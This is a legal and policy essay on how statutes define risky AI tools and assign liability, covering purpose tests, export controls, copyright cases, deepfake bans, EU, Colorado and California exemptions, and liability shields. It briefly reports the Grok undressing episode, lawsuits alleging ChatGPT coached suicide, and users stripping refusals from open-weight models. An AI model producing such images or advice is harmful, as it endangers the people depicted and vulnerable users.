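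## Definitions by what a tool is made for

Finding a flaw in a payroll program takes the same skill whether the finder means to repair it or exploit it. A law could therefore define a hazardous tool by what somebody made, sold or kept it for, regardless of the skill involved. Purpose tests are much older than AI, and some work well. But lawmakers wrote most of them for things with one main use, and a general AI assistant has thousands of uses.

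### The general purpose criterion

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It does not list specific agents. Similarly, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 treats toxic chemicals as chemical weapons unless the holder intends them for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and their types and quantities fit that purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion, a term unrelated to general-purpose AI models.

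Chlorine shows why the drafters did not simply ban dangerous substances. Armies used it as a weapon in the First World War, but waterworks disinfect drinking water with it. The criterion allows that use while forbidding armies to fill shells with chlorine. It also covers poisons that nobody has invented yet, which a list cannot do. The chemical convention does have lists, but they mainly set out what states must declare and what inspectors may check.

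The words "types and quantities" keep the test from depending entirely on what the holder claims to intend. A clinic can treat muscle spasms with tiny doses of botulinum toxin, so it has no need for a kilogram. But a state can still lie about its purpose. The Soviet Union joined the biological convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, partly in institutes that officially did civilian research. The convention has no inspectors who could have checked.

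The criterion is hard to apply to an AI model for two reasons. First, a model has no quantity, since one copy can answer a single question or a million. The nearest equivalent is probably the level of detail in its answers. A doctor needs to know how a nerve agent affects the body and which antidote works, but not the temperature at which to make it. Second, the test in the treaties is the purpose of whoever has the agent, but a model's developer and its millions of users have different purposes.

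### The control on "intrusion software"

An export control on spyware shows what can happen when drafters describe how a tool works instead of its harmful purpose. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states, 41 at the time, that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods to control and apply the controls through their own laws. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) recounts that the Arab Spring revealed that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents. In 2013 Britain and France persuaded the group to add "intrusion software" to its list.

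Under the definition, the software had to be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a computer's protections. It also had to either extract data or change a program's "standard execution path", meaning the normal order of its steps, so that the program would run instructions from outside. The definition did not mention dissidents, governments or spying.

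The group controlled products "specially designed" to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, along with the technology for developing such software, but not the software itself. "Specially designed" refers to a product's technical purpose. A console for running spyware is specially designed to communicate with intrusion software, and so is a sandbox, a sealed environment in which defenders run captured malware to see what it does.

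To carry out the agreement, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), that would have required a licence to export covered items to any country except Canada. The rule expressly covered penetration-testing products, which security firms use to attack a customer's network with permission and find its weaknesses. It also covered unpublished commercial research on how to exploit flaws. The department would normally have refused a licence for anything with "zero-day" capabilities, which exploit flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about, or "rootkit" capabilities, which help hide an intruder.

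Sergey Bratus, a security researcher at Dartmouth College, told the department what else the wording would catch. Bratus (2015) listed, among other things:

- malware sandboxes, which are part of most antivirus engines;
- software for building or running rescue tools, such as one from Cisco that broke into a piece of ransomware to recover the victim's decryption key;
- programs that write test attacks automatically, to prove to a software maker that a flaw is serious;
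- systems for running security courses and competitions, in which students attack deliberately faulty software.

Researchers often prove that a flaw exists by making the faulty program open the Windows calculator. Bratus pointed out that this harmless demonstration met the definition of intrusion software, because the program's developers never meant it to open a calculator. Explaining the method privately to a foreign graduate student in the United States could have required a licence, because US rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export. Published research was exempt, but researchers often work under confidentiality agreements and report a flaw to the software's maker before anyone else. Bratus thought the rule would favour attackers, because defenders protect large networks and so depend more on automated tools.

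The department received almost 300 comments and withdrew the proposal. In 2016 the United States tried to have the control removed or narrowed, but the other members did not agree. The group finally changed the text in December 2017. According to the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021), there were three main changes:

- The control on hardware and software now referred to "command and control" of intrusion software, which describes a spyware console better than a sandbox.
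- The control on technology no longer applied to information that people exchange to report a flaw or respond to an attack.
- Products that only provide basic software updates were excluded.

Hinck noted that the broad definition of intrusion software remained, so it was unclear how much the changes helped makers of defensive tools that did neither of the two exempt activities.

The October 2021 US rule relies much more on the people involved. An exporter can send these items to most countries without applying for a licence, but tighter limits apply to government customers in certain countries. The exporter also needs a licence if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to interfere with a computer system "without authorization by the owner, operator, or administrator".

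The owner's permission distinguishes a penetration test from an attack, and no description of the software could have included it. The final rule is therefore a large improvement on the 2015 proposal. But it depends on exporters being able to identify and question their customers. A company that sells ten copies of a hacking tool a year can do that, but one that offers an AI assistant to the public or puts a model's weights online mostly can't.

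### Video recorders, file sharing and internet access

US copyright law has dealt for decades with products that people use both lawfully and unlawfully. Universal and Disney sued Sony because owners of its Betamax video recorder used it to copy the studios' programmes. Sony won in the Supreme Court in 1984 by five votes to four. The Court borrowed a rule from patent law and held that selling copying equipment is lawful if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Recording a programme to watch later was such a use. Ochoa (2026) notes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that testimony from the children's television host Mr Rogers, who was happy for families to record his show, may have decided the case.

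Under the Sony rule, a product can be lawful even if most people use it unlawfully. The makers of two file-sharing programs, Grokster and Morpheus, relied on this rule and won in a lower court. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that a company is liable if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting copyright infringement. As evidence of that aim, the Court noted that the companies had courted former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that had shut down after a lawsuit, had made no attempt to filter out infringing files, and earned more from advertising the more people used the software. The Court added that failing to filter would not have been enough by itself to make them liable.

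*Cox v. Sony*, decided on 25 March 2026, concerned a service instead of a product. Over two years, record companies had sent the internet provider Cox more than 163,000 notices that its customers were sharing music illegally. Cox closed 32 accounts for repeated infringement and hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled that Cox was not liable for its customers' infringement.

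Seven justices held that a provider is liable only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. Proving this requires showing that the provider either induced the infringement or offered a service "tailored to" it, meaning one with no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Knowing that some customers infringe is not enough. Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed with the result but would have kept liability for aiding and abetting, the theory that failed on the facts in *Taamneh*. They warned that internet providers now face no realistic prospect of liability, whatever they know about their users.

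Ochoa criticises the majority for ignoring the difference between products and services. Sony sold a recorder and never dealt with the buyer again, while Cox had a continuing relationship with its customers and could stop serving those it knew were infringing. An AI developer that releases a model's weights is in Sony's position, whereas one that runs an assistant on its own computers is in Cox's. The second developer has far more information than Cox did, because it can read its users' requests.

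The law firm Knobbe Martens (2026) thinks the decision could affect generative AI services. But it is a copyright decision, and a legislature writing a law on weapons would be free to reject it and would have good reason to. An assistant that explained how to make nerve agents would still have millions of harmless uses, so it would not be tailored to weapons, and its developer would not have induced anyone to build one. The Sony rule makes sense for films because one illegal copy does little damage compared with the loss of a useful machine, but a single misuse involving a mass-casualty weapon could outweigh the benefits of a great deal of ordinary use.

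### Image generators and the Grok episode

In early 2026, users of the social network X got its chatbot, Grok, to digitally undress real women and, in some cases, children in photographs. Specialised "nudify" apps had offered this for years. But Grok was a general assistant that its developer, xAI, had not built for abuse, so a law against tools made for abuse would probably not have covered it. Several legislatures have since had to decide whether to cover only purpose-built apps or general systems as well.

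Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) makes it an offence in England and Wales to "make or adapt a thing for use for creating" sexual images of children, or for facilitating their creation. Possessing, supplying or offering such a thing is also an offence, and the maximum sentence is five years in prison. The government settled on this wording in March 2026, when the Home Office minister Lord Hanson described the change as minor and meant to clarify the offence, according to Hansard (2026). Section 72 was not yet in force in late July.

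The words "make or adapt" divide responsibility sensibly. If an offender trains an ordinary image model further on abuse images, the offender has adapted it, and anyone who knowingly keeps a copy also commits an offence, but the original developer does not. However, a general model that can already produce such images without adaptation is not a banned generator, even if someone uses it for nothing else. The images are still illegal, so the police can prosecute the user for those, but the section cannot be used to make the developer fix the model.

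Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, deals with fake intimate images. A person commits an offence by making, adapting or supplying a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". A court decides whether the thing was for that use by considering what a reasonable person would think in all the circumstances. A label that reads "for artistic use only" would therefore not protect the supplier of an app advertised for making fake nudes of classmates. A defendant has a defence if it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from making such images without consent.

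Because section 99 also applies to suppliers, a tool's purpose can change as it passes from one company to another. Somebody who puts a general image model behind a website called "Undress Anyone" supplies it for that use, even if its developer made it for designing posters. It is less clear whether the section would cover a case like Grok's. A reasonable person would probably say that xAI supplied a general assistant. But if a company kept offering the feature unchanged through weeks of public complaints, a prosecutor could argue that the circumstances had changed.

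### Foreseeability in the EU ban

The European Union went further and expressly covered general systems. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act contained no ban on non-consensual intimate deepfakes. The Council and the Parliament both added one in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The additions followed a scandal and pressure from 57 members of the Parliament, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026). The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Paul Weiss (2026).

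The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) prohibits putting an AI system on the market if it generates sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. A provider breaks the rule in either of two situations:

- Generating such material is the system's intended purpose.
- Such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse that people report.

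The ban applies to a deployer, which uses the system under its own authority, only if the deployer uses the system for the purpose of making such material. A design studio that uses an image model with weak safeguards to draw furniture does not violate the ban, even though the model's provider may have.

The condition about foreseeable outcomes does cover Grok, along with almost every capable image generator. Anyone who offers one to millions of people can foresee that some of them will ask for nude pictures of a neighbour. The case then depends on the system's safeguards, and what the provider meant the system to do hardly matters. According to the regulation's preamble, safeguards can include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abusive accounts. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material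 or make it sufficiently unlikely.

This rule is wide but does limited damage to ordinary uses, because the regulation describes the forbidden pictures so closely. An app that shows shoppers how a coat would look on them changes the clothes in a photograph, as a nudify app does, but the preamble permits it as long as it exposes no intimate parts or has the person's consent. The ban on non-consensual images does not cover cartoons or adjusting the contrast of an existing picture. If a provider blocks too much, some legitimate images will be lost, which is a much smaller loss than if an assistant refused to write emails or fix code.

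Open-weight models are the hardest case because a developer can't filter what a model produces on somebody else's computer, and users can often remove the model's refusals. The regulation leaves open whether removing refusals is a "significant technical modification", much as President Biden's order on AI left open what counted as an easy modification. Under the preamble, though, corrective measures should be reasonable given how the provider released the system, including as open source.

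The main federal law in the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Because the law does not regulate a tool's purpose or safeguards, it avoids any dispute over what a general model is for, but it applies only after somebody has posted the image.

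The table applies the tests to three image generators. For comparison, it includes the copyright rule after *Cox*, treated as if it governed abusive images.

| Test | App built and sold for abuse | General model with strong safeguards | General model with weak safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK section 72: made or adapted for child abuse images | Covered | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| UK section 99: made or supplied for fake intimate images, as a reasonable person would see it | Covered | Not covered | Unclear |
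| EU ban: intended purpose, or foreseeable outcome without adequate safeguards | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| *Cox*: induced, or tailored to the unlawful use | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

### Weapons and hacking help from a general assistant

A test based only on intended purpose would exempt the general assistants that worry legislators most, because no large developer makes its assistant for building weapons, and each could say so in its terms of use. The test would still cover a chatbot that criminals sell for writing ransomware, and it would never cover payroll software.

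Legislators could instead copy the EU's approach and cover an assistant if help with a weapon is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the safeguards are inadequate. Payroll systems would still be excluded, provided that the law applied the foreseeability test to what a system produces and not to the eventual harm. A payroll system foreseeably produces payslips, which don't explain how to build a weapon, even if somebody spends the wages on one.

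The law would then need a description of the forbidden output as precise as the EU's description of intimate images. For biological and chemical weapons, that description could follow the general purpose criterion and cover instructions of a type and level of detail that have no justification for peaceful purposes in the hands of the general public. It would cover a complete production route for a nerve agent but not an explanation of how the antidote works. Regulators would apply the Sony rule's test of substantial harmless uses to each kind of answer rather than to the whole assistant.

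Some answers would still be hard to classify. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to reconstruct a dangerous virus, and it would need the same instructions as an attacker. Under the treaties, what matters in such cases is who holds the agent and why. Verified access can work similarly if the developer checks the laboratory's permits, but this isn't possible for open-weight models.

A list of forbidden outputs works less well for hacking. Suppose two people ask an assistant to break into the same power company's network, and one has a contract with the company to test it. The assistant would write the same program for both. A law that banned the program would repeat the mistake of 2013, and a law based on what the assistant was made for would cover neither request. The only relevant difference is the contract, which the developer can check but the model usually can't.

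The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the "covered frontier models" in President Trump's order of June 2026 to the dual-use technologies on the Wassenaar list. The order may have the same problem as the list, since a test of hacking skill will also select the best defensive models, just as the definition of intrusion software included sandboxes. For hacking, purpose works better as a condition of verified access than as a definition. A legislature could let developers offer the strongest tools to people who show that they own the target system or have its owner's permission, and require developers to end a user's access when they have reason to know that the user has neither.

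## Exemptions for ordinary tasks

A law can define a broad risky category and then list the ordinary work that falls outside it, instead of describing a dangerous tool precisely. Mowshowitz suggested this kind of exclusion for productivity gains in SB 1047. Several laws on hiring software and companion chatbots include similar lists. These laws deal with unfair decisions and emotional harm, not weapons, but their drafters also had to keep a general assistant's everyday work out of a category meant for something else.

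### High-risk uses in the EU

The EU's AI Act has rules for high-risk systems that are separate from its compute presumption for general-purpose models. Annex III lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including hiring, education, policing and migration. A system intended for one of these uses is normally high-risk, so its provider must assess and reduce its risks and make sure people can oversee it.

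On its own, the list would also cover a lot of clerical work, such as filing job applications. Article 6(3), which the European Commission's *Article 6* reproduces, therefore exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, and a system qualifies by meeting any one of four conditions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrate them with examples like these:

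| Condition | Exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Filing visa documents in fixed folders | Labelling the documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving the result of completed human work | Correcting the grammar of a finished asylum decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Checking completed benefit decisions for inconsistencies | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
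| Preparing for an assessment | Showing an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending how to decide the case |

A system that meets one of these conditions is still high-risk if it profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Predicting who will be a reliable employee is profiling, while grouping people by age or height may not be. In the guidelines' example, a system that looks for departures from a company's past hiring decisions would normally qualify for the exemption, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

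The provider decides whether its own system is exempt. It has to document its reasons before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can check the assessment later and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. This makes the exemption quick to use, but the provider is the first to interpret "narrow" and has a reason to read it broadly.

### Sorting, summarising and ranking job applications

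Suppose an employer gives an AI assistant 400 applications for a job, and the assistant sorts them by date, summarises them, and then ranks them. Annex III covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, so each step needs an exemption.

An AI assistant that sorts job applications by date performs a narrow procedural task. The European Commission would also exempt a system that organises CVs in a searchable database, schedules interviews or thanks people for applying. The order can still affect who gets the job, since a tired manager may read the first 50 applications and stop. But the assistant does not evaluate the applicants, and the employer can easily understand and change a date order.

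Summaries are harder to classify. The guidelines have no example of them in hiring, and their closest examples suggest different answers. Neutral summaries of asylum interviews are exempt as preparation, as long as the system adds nothing, does not judge the applicant's credibility and does not connect the statements to the law. But a system that summarises or selects the key arguments from a court transcript may be high-risk.

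Cutting a two-page CV to 50 words means deciding what to leave out. If the assistant mentions one applicant's two-year career break but omits another's, it may change their chances without giving either a score. Under the guidelines, analysis that influences who reaches the next stage counts as filtering. A summary that always lists the same facts, such as degrees, employers and dates, would therefore probably be exempt. One that calls an applicant "a strong communicator with limited experience" probably would not be, and it may also count as profiling.

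Ranking applicants by suitability is clearly high-risk. One of the guidelines' examples is a tool that gives recruiters a "top 5", and it is high-risk even though the recruiters can overrule it. Such a ranking would usually also involve profiling, which rules out every exemption.

If one hiring assistant does all three jobs, the sorting loses its exemption too. The guidelines treat components that together influence a decision as a single system, and do the same for AI agents that work together. Otherwise a company could divide a ranking tool into parts that each looked clerical. Only parts that are separable, and that the provider puts into service independently, get their own assessment.

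### When the assistant was not made for hiring

The rule on combined systems works for a product sold for hiring, but a recruiter can also use a general assistant. The recruiter might ask the same software to sort the applications on Monday and to suggest five people to interview on Tuesday.

Classification depends on the provider's intended purpose, as shown by its instructions, advertising and technical documents. According to the European Commission, if these materials present a system as useful for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses. A sentence in the terms of service excluding them is not enough if the advertisements show a recruiter using the system to compare candidates.

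Under this reading, many general assistants are high-risk by default, even for customers who only use them to write emails. That is far too broad, although a provider can avoid the classification by clearly excluding hiring in all its materials. In its guidance on elections, the European Commission also accepts limits on what the assistant does, such as a chatbot replying that it cannot give voting advice. Such refusals seem to be better evidence than a usage policy because a regulator can test them by asking the chatbot.

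If a provider excludes hiring from an assistant's intended uses and an employer uses it to rank applicants, the employer may take on the provider's duties because it has changed the system's purpose. This puts responsibility on the party that chose the new use. But a shop owner who pastes six CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best one is unlikely to know that doing so could bring those duties.

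Nobody has yet had to apply these exemptions in practice. The European Commission published the guidelines on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline, and only as a draft for comment. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed many high-risk duties, which National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes as its most significant change. The rules for Annex III uses now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) attributes the delay partly to a lack of technical standards, only one of which had appeared by that October.

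### Colorado's lists of ordinary technology

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 relied more on naming products. It defined a high-risk system as one that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about matters such as a person's job, loan or housing. It excluded a list of technologies, including calculators, databases, spreadsheets, spell-checkers and spam filters. It also excluded chatbots that answer questions, provided that a use policy prohibited discriminatory or harmful content.

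However, a listed technology lost its exclusion if it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. The same test determined whether a system was high-risk, so the list excluded almost nothing that the definition had covered, though it may have reassured software companies. For example, a spreadsheet that decided who got a loan was still high-risk, and a spell-checker that corrected a letter would not have been high-risk even without the list.

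The act never took effect. The legislature delayed its start from February to 30 June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, and the act then faced a federal lawsuit. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that Morrison Foerster (2026) describes as a lighter regime. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law applies from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it.

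The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers automated technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. The technology's output has to be more than a trivial factor, and it has to affect the outcome. The law kept a list of excluded technologies but changed it in several ways:

- Calculators, databases and spell-checkers are now excluded whatever anyone does with them.
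- Spreadsheets are excluded only if they require human analysis and use no machine learning or language models.
- A tool is excluded if an individual uses it "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review.
- A chatbot is excluded only if its use policy bans using its content in consequential decisions, and nobody markets, configures or intends it for them.

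The unconditional exclusions are no longer circular, but they depend on what a product is called. A company could call its software for ranking job applicants an "applicant database", and the law does not define a database. A court would probably look at what the software does, but the 2024 wording would have settled the matter. The new condition on spreadsheets handles changing products better, because a spreadsheet program with a built-in language model can do far more than arithmetic.

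In the hiring example, Colorado's law excludes sorting by date but covers a ranking that affects who gets the job. Summaries are again harder to classify, because two provisions treat them differently. One excludes tools used "solely" to summarise, whatever the summary contains. The other, which covers what counts as a consequential decision, protects summaries only if the system produces no score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the outcome. The summary that mentions "limited experience" might fail that condition but still qualify for the broader exclusion.

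The chatbot exclusion divides responsibility between employer and developer more clearly. If a recruiter asks a general chatbot for a shortlist, the recruiter intends to use it in a consequential decision, so the exclusion apparently no longer applies. The employer must notify applicants and explain the chatbot's part in any decision that goes against them. But the developer must give the employer documentation only if it marketed, licensed or otherwise supplied the chatbot for such decisions.

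Employers still have a timing problem because the law covers technology that affects an outcome, but they must give notice before using it, when they cannot yet know whether it will. The law allows a standing public notice, so a cautious employer can post one on its careers page instead of assessing each conversation. This is practical because posting a notice takes little effort. It would be much less practical if employers had to test the assistant for bias before every use.

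### A general assistant that becomes a friend

California's SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, regulates companion chatbots. As signed, it covers an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like answers and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by keeping up a relationship over several conversations. Three kinds of product are excluded:

- bots "used only for" customer service, a business's operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance;
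- video game characters that can talk only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct;
- stand-alone voice-controlled speakers that do not sustain a relationship or produce answers likely to provoke an emotional response.

Suppose Maria uses a general assistant for months to fix formulas in a payroll spreadsheet. After a divorce, she starts talking to it every night, and it remembers what she told it the evening before. The assistant could meet her social needs all along, so it met the main definition even before the divorce. Whether it was ever excluded depends on what "used only for" means.

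If the exemption depends on how each person uses the assistant, it stopped being an excluded productivity tool for Maria with her first late-night conversation but remains one for her colleague. If it depends on how all users use the assistant, any popular general assistant is a companion chatbot, because some of its users will treat it as a friend. If it depends on what the company offers the assistant for, a company could exclude its assistant by calling it a productivity product, even if millions of people confided in it.

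The duties in SB 243 make the reading based on individual users impractical. An operator must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts, including referring users at risk to a crisis service, before its companion chatbot talks to anyone, so it can't wait to see what a particular user discloses. Counting all users is therefore the most sensible reading for a general assistant. It affects ordinary users very little, because someone repairing a spreadsheet will never see the crisis message.

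Other duties fit a narrower reading of "companion chatbot". If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind them at least every three hours in a continuing conversation that they should take a break and that they are talking to an AI. If the whole assistant counts as a companion chatbot, a teenager who spends an afternoon debugging a school project would get the reminder too. That is a small annoyance, but the over-inclusion would be much more serious if the rule required the operator to end long conversations.

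People can use even a narrow product for other purposes. A passenger stranded overnight may tell an airline's customer service chatbot about a panic attack. If the airline let the bot discuss anything, it would be hard to claim that people use it only for customer service. The video game exclusion handles this better because it depends on what the character is unable to discuss. A game company can test that before release, and the result does not depend on who is playing.

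### Exempting a product, a task or a deployment

These laws are all hard to apply to general assistants because the same product can be exempt in one conversation and not in the next. Their drafters were mostly thinking of software with a fixed job, such as a calculator or an interview scheduler. For a general assistant, a legislature has to decide whether to exempt a product, a task or a deployment (a system as one organisation has set it up and limited it).

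| What is exempt | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A product | Spell-checkers in Colorado | Sellers and buyers know the answer in advance | A product can gain new abilities and keep its name |
| A task | Narrow procedural tasks in the EU | The rule follows what the system is doing | The task can change within one conversation |
| A deployment | Video game characters in California | An operator can test the limits before release | The exemption is useful only if the limits hold |

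Exempting payroll software as a product from a law on hazardous AI capabilities would protect the payroll firm at first. But if the firm added a general-purpose AI agent to the software, the product would still be exempt, even if the agent could explain how to make a nerve agent.

A task exemption would be worse, because a law that exempted drafting emails and ordering supplies would exempt most of what an agent does for a biologist who is secretly building a weapon. The EU's rule on combined systems removes the exemption when ordinary tasks serve a high-risk purpose. This is only a partial remedy, because the developer of the biologist's agent, unlike a provider of hiring software, may not know what its product is being used for.

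For a firm that uses an AI model to run payroll, exempting the deployment works best. A law could free the firm from any duties about weapons if the firm limits the model to reading timesheets and producing payslips, and checks that ordinary attempts to get around these limits fail. The exemption should not extend to the model's developer, because the same model may answer questions about nerve agents elsewhere. It also should not cover a copy of an open-weight model that someone has taken out of the payroll system and run without the limits.

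A general assistant cannot qualify for such an exemption without ceasing to be general, so its ordinary uses need another kind of protection. The law can apply each duty at the point when someone is able to perform it. A developer has to test a model for weapon knowledge before release, when there are no conversations to classify, so that duty should apply to the whole model without any exemption for tasks. A duty to review suspicious accounts can depend on what the user is doing, so Maria's spreadsheet would not trigger a review.

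## Who is liable for harms inside and outside the definition

A payroll firm that is exempt from a statute on catastrophic AI risk may still have to pay for its mistakes. Suppose its AI model sends 300 employees' wages to the wrong accounts and nobody can get the money back. No law on catastrophic risk covers this, but the employer can still sue the firm for breach of contract or negligence, and the firm may have a similar claim against the model's developer. Conversely, a catastrophe may clearly meet a statute's definition without anyone having to pay under that statute.

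### What triggers a penalty

The final SB 1047 used its definition of critical harm to set out what developers had to guard against, but not to determine when they owed penalties. In AGORA's copy of the bill, the main penalty applied only if a developer violated one of its duties and the violation caused a death, an injury or a loss of property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 per cent for a later violation. For a model trained with $150 million of computing, the maximum would be $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for a later one. The Attorney General could also seek damages and a court order.

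Suppose a developer released a model despite an unreasonable risk that it would help somebody make a nerve agent, and a user then injured one person with the agent. The injury would not be a critical harm, but the developer could still owe the penalty. If another developer complied fully with the bill and an attacker still killed a thousand people with its model's help, the deaths would be a critical harm, but that developer would not owe the penalty.

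Most disputes would probably have been about whether the developer took reasonable care. The bill listed four relevant considerations: the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks. None was conclusive, so a developer could not escape liability just by showing that its competitors were equally careless.

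SB 53 penalises a different set of failures. Under the State of California's law, a large frontier developer can owe up to $1 million per violation if it:

- fails to publish or submit a required document;
- makes a false or misleading statement that the law prohibits;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- does not follow its own safety framework.

Only the Attorney General can sue for this penalty. Because large developers have annual revenue above $500 million, a single penalty is always less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid false statements, but the penalty section does not apply to them.

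SB 53 does not list causing a catastrophe as a violation. If a model helps someone kill 60 people with a chemical weapon, its developer owes nothing under the law as long as it followed its framework, told the truth and reported the incident on time. A developer can owe a penalty for publishing a document late even if its model harmed nobody.

The duty to follow a framework also depends on what the developer promised, so a developer that promises less has fewer ways to violate that duty. Bullock (2026) notes in *Congress Should Do Something* that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its practices in cursory and general terms.

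New York's amended RAISE Act penalises the same kinds of failure. Bullock describes its transparency provisions, and those of Illinois's SB 315, as substantially identical to California's. New York's Department of Financial Services has some rulemaking power, which it could use to require more informative frameworks. Individuals cannot sue under the Illinois law, according to Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm*.

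### Savings clauses and ordinary lawsuits

Penalties under these laws do not go to victims, who must rely on other law for compensation. A provision that preserves other law is called a savings clause. SB 1047 had two. SB 53 has one, which makes the act's duties "cumulative" with those under other laws and leaves existing rights and remedies intact.

Without a savings clause, a developer could argue that by regulating only disasters with more than 50 victims, the legislature meant to leave smaller harms alone. The clause defeats that argument but does not create a new claim, so a victim still has to prove negligence, a defective product or some other recognised wrong. A developer that complied with SB 53 can still be found liable, because courts usually treat compliance with a safety statute as evidence of care but not as conclusive proof.

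SB 1047 would also have protected customers by voiding contract terms that shifted a developer's liability under the bill onto them. SB 53 has no such rule. A developer can therefore ask the payroll firm to cover any losses from lawsuits over the model, and a small firm may have little choice but to agree.

Several states have already sued over harms far below any catastrophic threshold. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. Its legal theories include negligence, strict liability (liability without proof of fault), public nuisance and deceptive trade practices (PPC Land, 2026). By November at least eight states had cases against the company, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). They allege, among other things, that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people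 to kill themselves. SB 53's single-incident rule would exclude such harms, which are spread across separate incidents.

### The Illinois liability shield

Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have shielded developers from liability for "critical harms" they had not caused intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer would have had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report at release.

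The bill's thresholds were 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The model had to cause or materially enable the harm through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through conduct without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a human did it. Several details made this definition broader than those in the California bills:

- A model qualified if it passed either the test of 10^26 operations or the test of $100 million in computing costs, while SB 1047 required both.
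- Autonomous conduct counted if the equivalent crime required only negligence, while SB 1047 required at least gross negligence.
- The harm did not have to arise from a single incident, as it does under SB 53.
- The definition had no exclusion for information that the public could already find.

Because SB 3444 was a shield, each of these details would have protected developers from more lawsuits.

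If an AI agent defrauded a million people of $1,200 each, its developer would want to keep the thefts separate under SB 53 but add them up to $1.2 billion under SB 3444, because that bill's liability shield would then cover them. A developer whose model ran payroll for a weapon-maker's employer would likewise have a reason to argue that payroll "materially enabled" the attack.

The threshold also has the perverse effect of making victims prove more when more people are hurt. Suppose a developer carelessly releases an agent that attacks people's medical devices without human involvement. If it seriously injures 99 people, all of them can sue for negligence. If it seriously injures one more, the shield applies and all 100 have to prove that the developer acted recklessly or intentionally.

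The conditions for the shield were easy to meet. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of the developer's tests, thresholds and precautions, and the bill set no minimum standard for them. A developer did not need new documents for a model it reasonably expected to be no riskier than one it had already evaluated in a similar way. Complying with another state's substantially similar framework also counted, so a company that already complied with SB 53 could probably have qualified without doing anything more.

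OpenAI supported the bill, telling Wired that the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses, according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). Presumably OpenAI thought that a developer facing ruinous lawsuits might hold back useful models. Until then, the company had mostly opposed bills that would make AI developers liable, according to a Wired passage quoted in *It’s just a bill* (Miller, 2026).

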